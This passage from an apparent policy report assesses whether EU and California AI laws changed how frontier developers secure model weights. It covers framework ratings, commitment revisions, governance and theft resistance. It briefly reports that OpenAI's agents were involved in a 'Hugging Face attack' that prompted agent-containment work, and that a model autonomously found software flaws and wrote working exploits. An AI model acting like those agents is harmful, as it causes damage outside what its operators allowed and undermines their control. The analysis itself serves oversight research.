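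*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides another baseline. It was published in December, after the European duty began but before California's did. Stelling and colleagues, then at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, because it spent nearly three pages describing them and named its encryption standards. xAI got zero because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

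| Rating | Date of evidence | What the raters scored | Scores on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | To 31 December 2024 | Public evidence that companies kept a promise to protect weights | OpenAI and Anthropic 67%, Google 33%, Meta 0%; xAI not included |
| AI Lab Watch | 13 July 2025 | Preparations for extreme security | Google 5%, Anthropic 3%, OpenAI, Meta and xAI 0% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Published December 2025 | Security measures written into frameworks | OpenAI and Anthropic 40%, Meta 10%, xAI 0% |

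The raters who gave OpenAI scores of 67%, 0% and 40% asked different questions, so the scores don't show that its security fell and then partly recovered. Only a repeat of the same rating could show a trend. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and if it kept the same criteria, comparing its new security scores with those from December would be a good next step.

### Five developers before and after

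The dates below show which security commitments came before the duties and which came with them. Some of the documents cover many risks besides theft.

| Developer | Before the duties | As the duties took effect | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: policy with two-person controls and an insider-risk programme. May 2025: narrows its ASL-3 security standard, then activates it | December 2025: first Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 | February 2026: rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026: fourth version of the compliance framework |
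| OpenAI | April 2025: second Preparedness Framework, with security controls for models of "High" capability | About May 2026: Frontier Governance Framework, for SB 53 and the Code | July 2026: describes how its work fits the Code |
| Google | February 2025: second Frontier Safety Framework, which recommends security levels based on RAND's | September 2025: version 3.0 | April 2026: version 3.1 |
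| Meta | July 2025: version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework | July 2025: refuses the Code | 2026: version 2 |
| xAI | February 2025: draft framework | August 2025: new version, after signing the Code's security chapter. December 2025: declares compliance with SB 53 | June 2026: adds a Security Goal and a US government security standard |

Anthropic's best-documented controls came before either duty took effect. It activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, about ten weeks before Article 55 applied, because it could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Days before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The duties therefore don't explain the new controls very well, and they can't be blamed for the narrower standard.

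Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 drew attention mainly because the company dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. The change that matters most for weights, to its commitments on security audits, was less visible. Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks in *Silent Revision* and found that Anthropic had moved these commitments into its compliance framework but did not connect them to that document when it explained the rewrite.

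Zhu counts a move of this kind as a weakening because the commitment is no longer in the main policy. In California, the move could instead strengthen the commitment, because skipping an audit promised in the compliance framework could break SB 53. Whether it would depends on how firmly Anthropic worded the promise. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of the framework from its website, so readers can't check whether the wording became weaker.

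xAI's documents show the clearest influence of the Code. "Security Goal" is the Code's own term, and xAI adopted it after signing the chapter that contains it. But xAI's choice of NIST 800-171, the Pentagon's standard for contractors, may have another cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists xAI among the companies actively seeking defence work. The company might have adopted the standard to win contracts even if California and the EU had never passed a law.

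### Publication: strong evidence of change

There is strong evidence that the duties changed what developers publish. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote new frameworks specifically for these duties, and probably would not have written them in this form without the laws.

Zhu's data help show whether the frameworks also became fuller. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers, counting any statement that commits a developer to do something, however weakly. Zhu treated a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, who had to act, how strongly it bound the developer or what followed from it. Six of the revisions were complete before SB 53 took effect, and six came after.

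| Material changes to commitments | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 52 | 121 |
| Strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 | 117 |

Developers added more than twice as many commitments in the later revisions as in the earlier ones. But Meta added 57 of them in one revision, and without Meta the later total is 64, a little above the earlier 52. Anthropic's rewrite accounts for 56 of the 117 weakened, removed or moved commitments. The two columns also cover different companies, and most of the commitments don't concern security, so these totals suggest that frameworks became longer, but they don't show that developers promised better protection for weights.

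The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and company survey answers collected by 3 June. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that they had "weak teeth". The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The institute did not grade spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it.

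Developers have not become noticeably better at explaining changes to their commitments, even though SB 53 requires a published justification for material ones. Zhu checked whether a reader of a developer's explanation would learn that a commitment had changed and in which direction. The explanations failed this test for 60% of changes across three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% across five revisions afterwards. With so few revisions, the increase could be due to chance, and Zhu doesn't attribute it to the law. The percentages are approximate because language models did much of the classification and nobody apart from Zhu classified the changes independently.

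xAI is the extreme case. Zhu found no explanation for any of its four revisions, including the one of June 2026, which contained 44 material changes. The omission could breach SB 53, unless xAI falls below the law's thresholds, can argue that the modification wasn't material in the legal sense, or published its reasons somewhere Zhu didn't find them. An investigator could settle this more easily than most questions about weight security, because it requires no access to xAI's systems.

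### Signatories, Meta and smaller developers

After refusing to sign the Code, Meta added 57 new commitments, more than in any other revision Zhu traced, so it didn't need to sign to publish more. The expansion is still consistent with an effect of the laws, because Article 55 and probably SB 53 bind Meta whether or not it signs.

The ratings show a similar pattern. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Meta's overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 on a scale where 4.3 is the best grade. The score of xAI, which had signed the Code's security chapter, fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all signatories, hardly changed. For their safety frameworks, Meta got a C-minus in July, xAI a D, and Mistral, another signatory, an F.

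These grades are a poor measure of how much signing the Code improved weight security. They cover much else, including how well chatbots resist harmful requests, and the institute added two indicators between the editions. For the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and it published its more detailed security commitments on 30 June, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. The institute urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework, but the Code doesn't require publication, so Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework that the experts never saw.

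Comparing developers above and below SB 53's thresholds is harder still, because without reliable figures for training computation, a researcher can't sort them into those the law covers and those it doesn't. By September 2026, only seven of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection had published at least two numbered or dated versions of a framework. Cohere and Magic, two small developers that are probably below the thresholds, had not, which fits the idea that legal duties prompt revisions. But Amazon and Nvidia hadn't published a second version either, and both have far more than $500 million in revenue. Naver, a South Korean company that may never have trained a model above 10^26 operations, had published at least two versions.

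### Internal governance: some evidence of change

Before SB 53 took effect, most developers had published little about who was responsible for severe risks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers a score of zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive in charge of such risks.

OpenAI has since divided responsibility for SB 53 and the Code between its American and Irish companies, which it would have had little reason to do without them. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update. Zhu notes that the wording follows SB 53 almost exactly. To keep this promise, someone at Anthropic has to track the changes and be able to defend them.

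The duties also seem to have affected whom companies tell about serious incidents. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. Without a duty to report such incidents, the company might have told only the victim and the public.

Formal responsibilities did change, but that doesn't show that anyone gained the power to insist on better security. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still couldn't tell which body inside Google could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. It also urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. No developer has published an example of a board ordering a weight-security upgrade to comply with Article 55 or SB 53.

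New governance arrangements will also become harder to attribute to the laws, because all five developers have signed the White House accord. If one of them creates a board committee in 2027 to receive auditors' reports, the accord will explain the change at least as well as SB 53 does.

### Technical controls: little evidence either way

Developers almost certainly improved some of their security controls after August 2025. It is hard to show that the duties led a developer to add any particular control, because it had several other reasons to do so.

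One reason is that developers' own policies already linked stronger controls to more dangerous models. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures followed this pattern, and so did the safeguards OpenAI activated in February 2026, when it first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability. By then, California law already required OpenAI to follow its own framework. OpenAI's policy may have determined which safeguards it needed, but the law gave it another reason to apply them.

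Agent incidents explain the work OpenAI announced in the summer and autumn of 2026 better than legal duties do. In press reports of its statements after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI presented the work as a response to what its agents had done and did not cite a legal duty. The work was mainly about containing agents, although some of the controls also help protect weights.

OpenAI did refer to a law when it described its EU Code practices, according to Daws. The announcement came just before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, which suggests that the law prompted it. But the timing doesn't show that the law prompted the practices themselves, some of which OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework more than a year earlier.

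Regulators acted during the same period, which makes it even harder to separate the causes. In late August, about six weeks after the attack, the AI Office asked developers how they prevented theft, and California opened its investigation in September. If OpenAI tightened access to its weights in September, it could have been reacting to its own agents, the AI Office, California or all of them.

Models' new cyber capabilities gave developers another reason to protect their weights. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. A thief who stole such a model could use it for serious cyberattacks, and the US government would question Anthropic about the theft. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Fable 5, a version of the model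 with safeguards, within days of its public release. A developer might therefore improve security to satisfy export officials rather than to comply with Article 55.

All of this makes it difficult to credit the duties with changes in how developers protect weights, but they may still have had an effect. Some of the Code's measures, such as access checks every six months, are specific enough that adopting them could be evidence of the Code's influence. If a developer reviewed access once a year until July 2025, signed the Code and then switched to every six months, the Code would be the most likely explanation. Encryption would be much weaker evidence, because most developers had good reasons to encrypt their weights long before the Code existed.

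The AI Office could look for evidence that the duties changed developers' practices by asking each developer when and why it introduced each control on the Code's list. A budget request from autumn 2025 that cited Article 55, together with system records showing when the control started working, would be strong evidence. The developer's recollection would be weaker evidence, because a company under investigation has a reason to say that it took its new duties seriously.

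### Resistance to theft: no public evidence

No developer has published a test showing that its weights became harder to steal after the duties began. Such a test would require similar testers to attempt the same break-in under the same rules before and after that date. The lack of any publicly known theft doesn't show that security improved.

Resistance to theft also depends on the attackers, who may have improved faster than the defences. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. If criminals obtained similar tools, a developer's weights could become easier to steal even as it added new controls. Developers can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, so nobody outside the companies can say which side has gained more.

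A developer that met RAND's SL3 in August 2025 may therefore no longer meet it, even if it kept every control, because organised criminals with the right AI model might now be able to carry out attacks that only state services could before. To check, testers could attack the developer's systems once with methods available in August 2025 and again with the best current tools. If only the second attack succeeded, the developer would need stronger controls, even if it had followed its framework faithfully.
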